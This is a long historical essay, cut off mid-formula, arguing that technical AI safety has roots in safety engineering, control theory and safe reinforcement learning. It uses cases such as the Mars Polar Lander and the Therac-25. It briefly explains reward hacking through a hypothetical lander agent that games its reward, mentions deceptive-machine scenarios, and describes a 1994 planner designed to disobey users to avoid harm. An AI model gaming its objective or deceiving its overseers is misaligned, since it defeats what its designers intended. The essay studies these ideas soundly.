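# Machine learning reliability and safety engineering as a separate origin of technical AI safety

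## The question: one origin of AI safety research, or several

Technical AI safety is research on methods that keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing unintended harm. Its researchers work on training procedures, tests, monitoring tools and mathematical guarantees, and mostly leave law, policy and ethics to other specialists. The field has grown quickly since about 2016, and scholars disagree about where it came from. Some trace it to philosophers and futurists who worried about superintelligence, or machines far more intelligent than any human. Others trace it to engineers who had already spent decades trying to keep aircraft, reactors and software from killing people.

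The philosophical account begins with speculation about machines more intelligent than humans. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, tell the history of "AI existential safety", by which they mean preventing AI from posing risks on the scale of human extinction. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) helped draw researchers and money to the subject while machine learning was advancing fast. In their 2026 conference paper *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg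 and Miller write that the field "originates with philosophers", and that the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" "operationalized" the philosophers' concerns as five technical research problems.

On the engineering account, AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that they dealt largely with practical problems, such as making classifiers cope with noisy data, defending systems against deliberate attack, and keeping machines that learn by trial and error within fixed limits. They argue that similar concerns were already long-standing in aviation, medicine and nuclear power, and that AI safety has "historical roots in systems engineering and safety practices".

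A stream is a body of work with its own problems, venues, people and funding that a historian can follow through time. The futurist stream consists of the academics and non-profits concerned with superintelligent AI since about 2000. The engineering side has three streams. Software assurance produces evidence that safety-critical programs are fit for use. Control theory, together with safe reinforcement learning, provides methods for keeping machines within limits while they act or learn. Robustness research is the study of how well a machine-learning system keeps working when its inputs or surroundings change, whether by chance or because of an attack.

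### Machine learning, and a lander on Mars

One accident explains most of the vocabulary. NASA launched the Mars Polar Lander in January 1999 and lost it during landing. The cause is uncertain, but *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, gives the most likely sequence. Each of the three legs carried a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched the ground. The software had to cut the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of that signal, or the craft might overturn. But the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, while the lander was still descending. Engineers knew about this, but the software requirements did not describe it, so the programmers did not allow for it. The software began using the sensor data at an altitude of 40 metres, registered a touchdown that had not happened, and shut off the engines.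 The lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

The example is imperfect because the requirements also included a general demand that the software guard against premature touchdown signals, which the program did not meet. But if we treat the specification as only the narrower instruction to cut the engines when a leg sensor signals contact, the program met it fully, and the lander crashed as a result.

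Engineers wrote the lander's rules by hand. In machine learning, a program extracts rules from examples. A model is a mathematical function f with adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and training is the process of adjusting them. Imagine a team that wants to train a touchdown detector. It collects sensor recordings x, labels each one y as "landed" or "still falling", and picks an objective function, which scores how well the model does. Usually the score is a loss L, a measure of error, and training searches for the parameters that make the average loss over the n examples as small as possible:

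(1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The recordings are the training data, and the readings the detector receives during the descent to Mars are the deployment data. The formula includes no deployment data. If the team recorded drops onto a test bed but never recorded a leg unfolding, the detector can score perfectly in training and still fire at the wrong moment. Researchers call this difference between training and deployment data "distribution shift."

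Reinforcement learning does without labelled answers. An agent, in this case the program that steers the lander, receives a description of the current state (altitude, speed, fuel, sensor readings) and selects an action (more thrust, less thrust, unfold the legs). The state changes, and the agent receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that links states to actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

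r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next and so on, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Now let the team give a reward of 1 the first time a leg sensor signals contact. A careful landing that takes T steps earns γ^(T−1), since the first step's reward counts in full. Unfolding the legs at once sets off the false signal and earns the full 1, so the better policy, by the stated objective, is to unfold the legs and fall. This is reward hacking: scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. There is also the matter of how the agent finds any of this out. Trial and error on real spacecraft costs a spacecraft per error, and researchers on safe exploration look for ways to learn by trial without serious or irreversible harm.

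### Reliability, safety, security and alignment

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its specified function for a given time under given conditions. Under the narrow specification, the engine cut-off's reliability was close to 1. Safety concerns harm, whether or not the system meets its specification. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson says she has seen hundreds of software-related accidents over 40 years, but none in which programmers had wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe. Testing offers little protection against flawed requirements because it only checks whether the program meets them.

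It is less clear how much safety depends on reliability. The notes for Fort Hays State University's *CSCI 441*, a course that uses Ian Sommerville's software engineering textbook, describe reliability as necessary but not sufficient for safety. Leveson writes that the two properties sometimes conflict. The answer depends largely on whether a system can stop without causing harm. For example, a lander that never leaves the launch pad is safe even though it is useless, but one that is 40 metres above Mars needs working engines to land safely.

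Systems engineers use the terms verification and validation to distinguish meeting a specification from achieving a good outcome. The glossary of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities from an international meeting of scientists, pairs verification with the question "did I build the system right?" and validation with "did I build the right system?" The cut-off software could pass verification against its narrow specification, but it should not pass validation.

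Security deals with people who intend harm, while safety in the traditional engineering sense deals with accidents. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a checksum, a short number computed from a message that lets the receiver detect damage from random noise. A checksum doesn't protect against an attacker, who can alter the message and compute a new one, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a false signal from a lander's unfolding leg is a safety problem, whereas a forged radio command to cut its engines would be a security problem. Lin and colleagues note that some researchers classify adversarial examples, inputs deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong, as AI safety and others keep them separate. Counts of AI safety papers therefore depend on which classification is used.

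The term "alignment", which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, causes more confusion than the other terms. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals that share the name. Under "task reliability", a system is aligned if it does what people want it to do. Under "social judiciousness", it must not create or worsen undesirable trends in society. "Takeover avoidance" concerns future systems powerful enough to pursue their own ends against human interests, and the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared in this context, around 2016. The lander's software was misaligned by the standard of task reliability, since NASA wanted a soft landing and did not get one, but the question of takeover hardly arises for it. The ideals can also conflict. A chatbot that states fewer falsehoods is an advance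 in task reliability, but Jha and colleagues point out that someone who fears takeover may object to it because it is more competent.

The historical dispute depends a good deal on how safety is defined. If safety means any effort to make machines do as people intend without hurting anyone, engineers were working on it long before Yudkowsky founded an institute, and the engineering account is true almost by definition. If it means preventing a takeover, the philosophical account is true in much the same way. Burden and colleagues chose to write a history of *existential* safety, which largely determines where that history starts. Technical AI safety in the broad sense, methods against unintended harm from AI, covers both kinds of work, and evidence is needed to show how they came to share a field.

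### Tests of descent

Descent is the traceable influence of one piece of work on another, through citation, people, money or borrowed method. Likeness is much easier to find. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom imagined a superintelligent system that turns the whole Earth into a paperclip factory because its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. This resembles the loss of the lander, since in both cases a machine exactly follows instructions that omit something important. NASA lost its lander before the paper appeared, so the loss could have influenced Bostrom, but the resemblance doesn't show that it did. People can meet the same problem independently, or draw on the same older source, such as the story of King Midas, whose wish the god granted to the letter.

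Both accounts seem to rely too much on resemblance. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh write that the risks in the AI literature "closely mirror" those in established fields of technological safety. Roytburg and Miller relate the "negative side effects" of the 2016 paper to Bostrom's paperclips, and its "reward hacking" to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive machines. Either account may be right about the history, but a resemblance between two ideas doesn't show which one came from the other.

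Historians of ideas have disagreed about how to establish influence. On a strict standard, one must show that the later author knew the earlier work, could not have found the idea elsewhere, and could not have reached it alone. Hardly any case meets the last condition. Quentin Skinner's *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969) warns that researchers' expectations can turn history into mythology. The Finnish historian Markku Hyrkkänen, in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, judged it practically impossible to prove intellectual influence at all. That seems too pessimistic for a field this young, whose members publish most of their work and can mostly still be asked about it. Proof may be impossible, but five kinds of evidence can make influence more or less likely.

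Dates are the simplest evidence of whether one line of research descended from another. Nobody can borrow from a paper that does not yet exist, so finding out who posed a problem first can rule out descent, though it cannot establish it. Dates also help avoid mistaking later ties between the fields for a shared origin. For example, participants in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's 2026 exercise openly adopted what they call the "classic safety engineering framework". This shows that their 2026 work descends from safety engineering, but not that earlier AI safety research does.

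A citation suggests that an author knew of a work. Researchers cite work they drew on, but they also cite to satisfy reviewers or to fill out a paragraph of background. Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to measure the distance between research communities, partly because they consider citations noisy. A citation deserves more weight when the later paper adopts a definition or an argument from the cited work than when it only lists the work among several others.

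Researchers can bring influences from their training that their papers don't record. Someone with a doctorate in control engineering who joins a laboratory concerned about superintelligence probably brings habits of proof and a sense of what makes a good problem, unless they changed fields to get away from those things. Funding is harder to interpret. A foundation concerned about extinction may start a line of research, or it may pay for work that the same researcher was already doing, in which case the grant explains the work's growth but not its origin. The researcher's publications from before the grant can help distinguish the two cases.

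Borrowed methods are the best evidence of the five. Anyone could think that a learning machine should avoid irreversible mistakes, but two groups are much less likely to arrive independently at the same constrained optimisation problem, with the same approximations and the same way of measuring success. If the later paper also cites the earlier one, and one of its authors studied with one of the earlier paper's authors, coincidence is a very weak explanation.

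Even strong results on all five tests would not show which origin was the main one. If statisticians posed the problem of distribution shift, and worked on it for their own reasons, before they had any dealings with the futurist stream, then that problem would have a separate origin. But showing that engineering and statistics were the *main* origin of technical AI safety would require some way to compare the relative weight of a theorem, a grant and a generation of recruits. A field could take most of its methods from engineers and most of its money and newcomers from people afraid of superintelligence.

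A founding research director of Britain's AI Security Institute, who has long belonged to the community worried about extinction, recalls in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that the term "AI safety" came into use around 2015. The author sees its adoption as an effort to make work on existential risk respectable by broadening it to include problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. This is one participant's reading of other people's motives. If it is accurate, people chose the term for how it presented the work, and two papers from those years that use it may have no other connection.

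## Assuring safety-critical software and early AI, 1980s to 2015

Between 1985 and 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients in North America, several of whom died. The machine treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread a weak electron beam over the patient. In X-ray mode, the machine fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which turned it into X-rays. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path, and a computer had to make sure that the strong beam never came on without the target in place.

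In 1986 an operator of a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons within about eight seconds. The screen showed the correction, but the program was still setting the magnets and did not register the edit. It moved the turntable into position for electrons but left the beam at X-ray strength. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that an earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same software fault. The fault hurt nobody on that model because independent electrical interlocks stopped the beam and blew a fuse. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had left those interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

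This is the basis of Leveson's argument that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its individual components. An engineer who read only the code would have found the same fault in both machines and could not have told which one would kill patients. *Software System Safety* (Uber, 1988), a study for NASA, similarly argued that software is harmless in itself and creates hazards through its connections with hardware. The manufacturer, however, looked for single faulty parts. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, it blamed a switch that sensed the turntable's position, modified its machines, and claimed they were safer by at least five orders of magnitude. That December, a modified machine overdosed a woman in Yakima, Washington, as Leveson and Turner recount.

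The Therac-25 is in one way a poor example of how computer-related accidents happen. Leveson and Turner call it unusual because it involved coding errors, while most such accidents come from flawed requirements. But the machine had so few written software requirements that it is hard to say which kind of error came first.

### From a hazard to a safety case

Engineers begin by identifying hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm. For the Therac-25, the main hazard was the strong beam being on while the target was absent. The team lists these hazards, ranks them by severity, and asks how each could arise. It usually does this before anyone writes code, because a hazard may be easy to design out at that stage.

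A fault tree then works backwards from one hazard. The hazard is at the top, with its possible causes below, joined by logic gates. Under an OR gate, any one cause is enough, and for rare events the probabilities roughly add. Under an AND gate, all the causes must occur together, and if they are independent the probabilities multiply. Suppose the software commands the deadly combination once in 10,000 treatments, and a separate interlock fails to stop one in 1,000 of those commands. The probability of the hazard is then 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³, or one in ten million, per treatment, compared with one in 10,000 without the interlock.

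The manufacturer drew a fault tree for the Therac-25 in 1983. Its analysts excluded programming errors on the ground that testing had reduced them, and assigned a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "computer selects wrong mode" without justifying the number. Such calculations are also weak where they assume that failures are independent. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years later, Leveson observes that where designers still provide hardware backups, software often controls those too. One faulty program could then cause both of the failures joined by an AND gate.

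The tree shows engineers how much depends on each function, and they use this to assign the function an integrity level. IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial control systems, has four levels. A safety function that runs continuously must have a dangerous failure rate below one in 100,000 hours at level 1 and below one in 100 million hours at level 4. These figures apply to the whole function, including hardware. For the software itself, standards mostly prescribe activities. A higher level requires more reviews, more thorough tests and more independence between the people who write a program and those who check it. It is uncertain whether this extra work makes the software correspondingly safer, and *Software Safety Arguments*, a paper from within the profession, questions how much evidence there is that the prescribed processes are effective.

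Verification comes next. The team checks the detailed design against the requirements, then the code against the design, so that someone can trace every line of code back to a requirement. Testing samples a program's behaviour, while formal verification, which is much more expensive, uses mathematical proof to cover all permitted inputs at once. *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988), a report for NASA, describes how a proof-checking program led John Rushby's group at the research institute SRI International to major flaws in the published proof of a well-known algorithm for synchronising clocks. But like any verification, a proof can't show that the specification is right.

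Finally, the team assembles a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical works explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. A safety case for a radiotherapy machine might open with the claim that no patient will receive the strong beam directly. The argument would divide this into smaller claims, such as that the interlock detects a missing target and that no software fault can disable the interlock, and attach test results or proofs to each. This structure makes gaps easier to see. If the only evidence that the software will never select the wrong mode is a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, a reviewer would know to ask how that number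 was obtained.

### Why testing is not enough

It would be simpler to run the system for a long time and count its failures. Suppose a program passes n independent trials without a failure. If it fails with probability p on each trial, a clean run has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which so clean a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

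Statisticians call this the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes it as very accurate for large n. After 300 treatments without a fault, a machine might still fail once in every 100 treatments.

If a continuously running system has λ failures per hour, its chance of running t hours without failure is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when λt is about 3. Engineers commonly require that catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, takes 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the failure-free hours for each level of IEC 61508. The table adds the aviation target and converts the hours into years.

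| Target | Maximum failures per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Years of testing, one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| Level 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 |
| Level 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 |
| Level 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 |
| Catastrophic failure, airliner | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 |

Ten thousand computers running day and night would cut the last figure to 34 years. But a single failure invalidates the result, and testing must then start over because the corrected program counts as a new one.

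In 1993 the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined the obvious ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They first considered extrapolation. Programs improve as programmers remove bugs, so a curve fitted to the early failures might predict the later ones. They took an experimental program whose probability of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over five corrections, and fitted a line to the logarithm of that probability. The line reached the level needed for a flight control computer after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because hardly any test would trigger the bugs that remained.

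The other way round was redundancy. If three teams write the same program separately, each version fails on one input in a million, and a majority vote decides the output, then independence would make the system's failure probability

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹²

per input. In an experiment by John Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs each. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, presumably because the programmers had found the same parts of the problem hard. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment could establish independence for very reliable programs, since the coincidences that matter would be too rare to observe.

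Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief and updates it on evidence, doesn't solve the tester's problem either. If the prior treats all failure rates as equally likely, then after t₀ hours without failure, the probability that the next t hours will also be failure-free is t₀/(t₀ + t). So a program that has run for a year without failure has an even chance of running another year without one. Much greater confidence has to come from something other than the test. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, also from 1993, thought that no new mathematics would change this, because the problem is a lack of evidence.

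Even a feasible test depends on conditions that are hard to meet. The observers must catch every failure, and the test inputs must follow the same distribution as those in later use. Ladkin describes software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurred at the old site but sometimes occurs at the new one, a perfect record at the old site does not show that the software will be reliable at the new one. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not use satellite positioning signals, but it soon stopped working properly when they turned on a jammer. Machine-learning researchers would recognise the maintenance-mode example as distribution shift. Littlewood and Strigini had already listed the realism of test data among the assumptions that could fail, so reliability engineers knew the problem well.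 However, this is no evidence that statisticians or machine-learning researchers learned it from reliability engineers.

Engineers have largely given up on measuring the highest levels of reliability. Aviation standards call for evidence of good practice instead, and the committee behind them said it had no trustworthy way to estimate the probability of remaining software errors. Littlewood and Strigini considered this insufficient and preferred to design systems that don't need such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines, for example, did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 trials without a failure support that figure, and any further reliability must come from separate protection systems. Bishop argues in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that engineers may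 also take credit for safeguards outside the software and for the correction of faults found in service. Correcting faults reduces the total number of accidents over a fleet's lifetime, but it doesn't protect the passengers on the flight that reveals the fault.

### Expert systems and the question of how badly they may perform

By the mid-1980s NASA was considering AI programs for the cockpit that would diagnose faults or advise pilots on fuel and thrust. Most would be expert systems, which apply if-then rules drawn from human specialists. NASA paid Rushby to find out whether software assurance methods would work on them.

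He answered that they mostly would not, because they all need some way to tell when a program has failed. Expert systems rarely had a specification. Their builders added a rule whenever they met a case the old rules did not cover, and stopped when the results seemed good. A small change in the input could also send the search for an applicable rule down another path and produce a very different output, so extrapolating from test cases was risky. He found no systematic failure data for any AI software.

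Evaluators could compare a program with human experts, but this gave an odd standard. The Stanford program MYCIN recommended treatments for infections, and its evaluators mixed its recommendations with those of nine people, from students to faculty members, before a panel judged them blind. The panel accepted 65% of MYCIN's recommendations and no more than 62.5% of any person's. On this evidence the program was as good as the people, but the panel still rejected about a third of its advice. For programs that diagnose faults in well-understood machines, such as electrical circuits, Rushby suggested injecting faults into a mathematical model of the machine, giving the symptoms to the program, and checking whether it names the right fault. A computer can run this test automatically on thousands of cases.

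Rushby's main proposal was to divide requirements into service and competency requirements. Service requirements, such as input formats and processing speed, apply to any program, and engineers can check them in the usual way. Competency requirements concern expertise, and he split them into a desired level, which may be as vague as "about as good as an expert", and a minimum level, which states how badly the system may perform. For example, SRI had built a program that planned how to load army equipment into transport aircraft, including equipment to be dropped by parachute. Nobody could define or recognise an optimal plan, but the aircraft's centre of gravity had to stay within known limits at every stage of unloading, and a second, simple program could check any plan for that. Rushby thought that AI's acceptance in serious uses might depend more on formal guarantees of its minimum performance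 than on how well it usually performed.

He also recommended that engineers abandon rule-based systems that lacked a causal model, at least for critical applications. Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) continued the work by developing a formal definition of consistency for expert systems and two ways to specify such systems. In *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, French, Culbert and Hamilton, working at NASA's Johnson Space Center and IBM, attributed the reliability of expert systems to disciplined programming and testing, as with any other software, while acknowledging essential differences between the two.

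All of this work predates the futurist stream by more than a decade, and none of it grew out of fears about superintelligence. NASA funded it, and its methods came from software engineering.

### A planner that refuses to do harm

A few years later, Weld and Etzioni (1994), two AI researchers at the University of Washington, took up the problem from within AI. *The First Law of Robotics* began with Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They imagined a software agent that is told to free some disk space and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. They wanted a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal, that would avoid such harm.

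Their first device is a constraint called "dont-disturb". A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if no action in it makes C false where C was true at the start. In symbols, let W₀ describe the initial world and Wⱼ the world after action j. Then for every j and every instance Cθ of the condition,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

where ⊨ means that the description on the left makes the statement on the right true. For the disk, C might be "file f is on backup tape or still exists". The planner doesn't have to repair violations that it finds on arrival. It only must not add any, and for this reason no set of such constraints can contradict itself.

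Whenever the planner considers a new action, it checks each of the action's effects against each constraint and works out when they would clash. For example, deleting a file called "paper" clashes if the file is not on tape. The planner then has four options. It can disavow the effect if the effect was already true at the start, since the action then changes nothing. If the action does harm only under some condition, it can confront the effect by making sure that condition is false when the action is taken. It can evade the effect by satisfying the constraint another way, here by copying the file to tape before deleting it. If none of these works, it refuses the action and looks for another way to reach its goal, and if there is none, it disobeys the user.

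A weaker constraint, "restore", lets the planner change something temporarily if it tries to undo the change afterwards. For example, it may decompress a file to search it, but should then compress it again. The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, then adds clean-up steps, dropping any that prove impossible. Dont-disturb takes priority over a direct order, which takes priority over restore.

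The guarantee holds only under severe assumptions. The agent must know the whole state of the world, nobody else can change anything, and every action must have exactly the effects in its description. Somebody must also write down everything worth protecting. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that they had no good way to limit the use of resources that a task legitimately consumes. They also expected an agent that tried to stop people from harming themselves to be extremely annoying.

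Weld and Etzioni listed how the safety of agents relates to software safety as an open question, and cited a 1986 survey by Leveson. They did not cite Rushby, although his minimum competency requirement is similar to their dont-disturb constraint, in that both define the goal loosely and the forbidden outcomes exactly. Their method came from research on planning, where programs already checked whether one step of a plan would undo another. They had some contact with safety engineering, but this evidence suggests that the two proposals arose separately.

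### Neural networks in the air

Neural networks were harder to assure because their "rules" are numerical weights set by training rather than rules stated by an expert. In 2001 Paulo Lisboa reviewed safety-related neural networks for Britain's Health and Safety Executive and found products in routine use for cancer screening and for fire detection in office buildings. Assurance consisted largely of careful data collection, tests on unseen data, and a design that limited what the network could affect.

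NASA went further and let neural networks help fly a modified F-15 fighter. The network it flew in 1999 had been trained on the ground and then frozen, so engineers could check it against known aerodynamic data before take-off. In later flights, from the mid-2000s, a network kept learning in the air so that the controller could compensate for damage such as a jammed control surface. Ground tests could not cover a network that would change in flight, so the engineers limited the correction it could add to a conventional controller, and monitors could switch the aircraft back to that controller if something went wrong. Mathematical analysis gave conditions under which the errors would stay bounded, and Johann Schumann and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center built a tool that estimated during flight how far to trust the network's current output. These measures gave more assurance about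 the aircraft than about the network itself, in keeping with Leveson's view that safety is a property of the whole system.

Collision avoidance shows how much more engineers can do when they can write the requirement down. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers modelled encounters as a series of random events, penalised collisions heavily and needless alerts lightly, and had a computer calculate the best advice for each situation. The result was a table too large for anyone to read through.

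In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues verified part of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft that chooses its advice to pilots from a computed table. They defined a collision as one aircraft entering a flat cylinder around the other, 500 feet in radius and extending 100 feet above and below. For each piece of advice, they derived the relative positions and speeds from which it is safe, assuming that the pilot responds with at least a certain acceleration and the other aircraft holds its course. They proved these regions correct with a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. They then compared the regions with the table and found situations in which its advice was not safe by their theorem. The proof did not depend on how the table was produced, so in principle the same approach could work for a learned system.

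It worked because the inputs were few and had physical meanings, and because "too close" can be defined geometrically. By contrast, nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which is why engineers use machine learning to find pedestrians in a car's camera images. A set of labelled images stands in for the specification, but it covers only the images it contains, so the network can't be verified against a complete specification. The rule of three still gives an upper bound on the error rate, but only for roads, weather and cameras like those in the test.

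Reading a neural network's code reveals very little about how it will behave. A simple network's program repeatedly multiplies, adds and applies the same function, whether it recognises pedestrians or tumours. Its behaviour depends on perhaps millions of weights, which a reviewer cannot interpret individually. Testers commonly measure thoroughness by the share of a program's branches that their tests have exercised, but a single test image is enough to reach 100% if the network has no branches.

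The remaining option is Rushby's minimum requirement, which safety engineers tried again on deep learning after 2016. A simple monitor can keep a cargo plane's centre of gravity within limits without being able to plan the loading. But a monitor meant to catch pedestrians the camera misses has to detect pedestrians itself.

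## Control theory and safe exploration in reinforcement learning, 1990s to 2017

Safety monitors are easier to build when a few physical quantities, such as height, speed and angle, fully describe the machine. Control engineers mostly work with machines like this. They write equations for how the machine moves, design a controller (a rule that turns measurements into commands), and try to prove that the machine will behave acceptably under it.

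### What a control engineer can prove

A ball rolling across a level floor loses energy to friction until it stops. We can be sure that it will stop without working out where. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov generalised this reasoning in the late nineteenth century. A Lyapunov function L assigns each state a number, which behaves like an energy and shrinks as the machine moves. Let T be the set of states that the engineer wants to reach, and let L be positive everywhere outside it. If every step from a state s outside T leads either into T or to a state s′ for which

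L(s) − L(s′) ≥ Δ

where Δ is a fixed positive number, then the machine reaches T within L(s)/Δ steps, rounded up. If L starts at 12 and Δ is 3, four steps are enough, because after four steps outside T the function would have fallen to zero, and it is never zero there.

The equations themselves may be wrong, since nobody knows a machine's exact mass or friction. In robust control, the engineer specifies a set P of models that could be true and picks the controller that does best under the worst of them. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the version for learning agents as

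max over π of (min over p in P of E[R | π, p])

where π is the policy, p the model and R the total reward. A larger set P covers more mistakes but tends to make the controller more timid.

Reachability analysis identifies the states from which a controller can still keep the machine within its limits. Imagine a car heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. When the car is 20 metres from the wall it has hit nothing, but no controller can save it. To compute this in general, let h(s) be zero or less in permitted states and positive in forbidden ones. Then

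V(s) = min over π of (max over t ≥ 0 of h(sₜ))

is the worst violation that the best possible controller would suffer from state s onwards, and the safe states are those where V(s) ≤ 0. For the car, with h equal to minus the distance from the wall, V is 25 − 20 = 5. If wind could push the machine about, the engineer also takes the worst case over the wind. Computers find V for more complicated machines by solving what mathematicians call a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, but the cost of an exact solution rises steeply with the number of quantities in the state.

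### Criteria other than the average

A reinforcement learning agent usually starts without equations describing its environment and maximises its expected reward. *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Heger, 1994) illustrates the weakness of this criterion. In one of its examples, the first policy has an expected total reward of 311 + 2γ, where γ is the discount factor, but sometimes earns only 44 + 2γ. The second always earns 310 + 2γ. An agent that maximises expected reward chooses the first policy because its expected reward is one point higher.

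Heger proposed judging policies by their worst outcome instead. His algorithm, Q̂-learning, keeps an estimate Q̂ of the worst total that can follow from taking action a in state s. After each step, which brings a reward r and a new state s′, it replaces the estimate with

min{ Q̂(s, a), r + γ max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′) }

The estimate can fall but never rise, so a single unlucky outcome can lower it permanently, however improbable that outcome was. Chris Gaskett tested the algorithm in 2003 in a simulated world with a cliff and random movements. He found its pessimism so extreme that it did more harm than good, and its agents did not reach the goal.

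Control theorists already had a milder criterion, maximising (1/β) log E[exp(βR)]. For small β this is roughly E[R] + (β/2)Var[R], so a negative β penalises variation in the reward. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Mihatsch and Neuneier, 2002) describes worst-case criteria as typically too restrictive, and the exponential criterion as hard to turn into an algorithm that learns from experience without a model. Mihatsch and Neuneier instead gave extra weight to outcomes that were worse than the learner had predicted.

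Variance in returns is a poor measure of danger. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) defined risk as the probability of entering an "error state" and looked for good policies whose risk stays below a chosen threshold. In one example, an agent on a small grid earns 1 for reaching a goal and nothing for entering an error state, which ends the episode. A policy that steers the agent straight to the error states has no more variance than one that steers it to the goals, because it always earns nothing. The worst-case criterion can't distinguish the policies either, because the agent slips in a random direction on 21% of its moves, so any policy could lead to an error state.

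Geibel and Wysotzki applied their method to a tank with random inflows that feeds a distillation column. Engineers had already solved this problem under certain assumptions about the model, and the learning algorithm still worked without some of those assumptions. The method's drawback is that the agent learns where the error states are by entering them. García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that learning this way means repeatedly crashing a helicopter or bankrupting a company. Their own agent started from a safe but mediocre behaviour, varied it slightly, and handed control to a teacher whenever it met an unfamiliar state.

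### Two routes: a penalty or a limit

Suppose a robot can take a short route that gives a reward of 10, but on 2% of trips it falls somewhere it can't get out of and receives 0. A long route always gives 8. The short route's expected reward is 0.98 × 10 = 9.8, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes it. Under Heger's criterion, the robot takes the long route, because its worst outcome is 8 and the short route's is 0.

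A designer might add a penalty c for each fall. The short route is then worth 9.8 − 0.02c, which drops below 8 only when c exceeds 90. A penalty of 50, five times the value of a successful trip, does not change the robot's choice. The robot takes the short route every time until the penalty passes 90, then stops taking it altogether.

Now let the designer impose a limit instead, so that the robot may fall on at most 1% of trips. If it takes the short route with probability q, the problem is to maximise

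9.8q + 8(1 − q), subject to 0.02q ≤ 0.01

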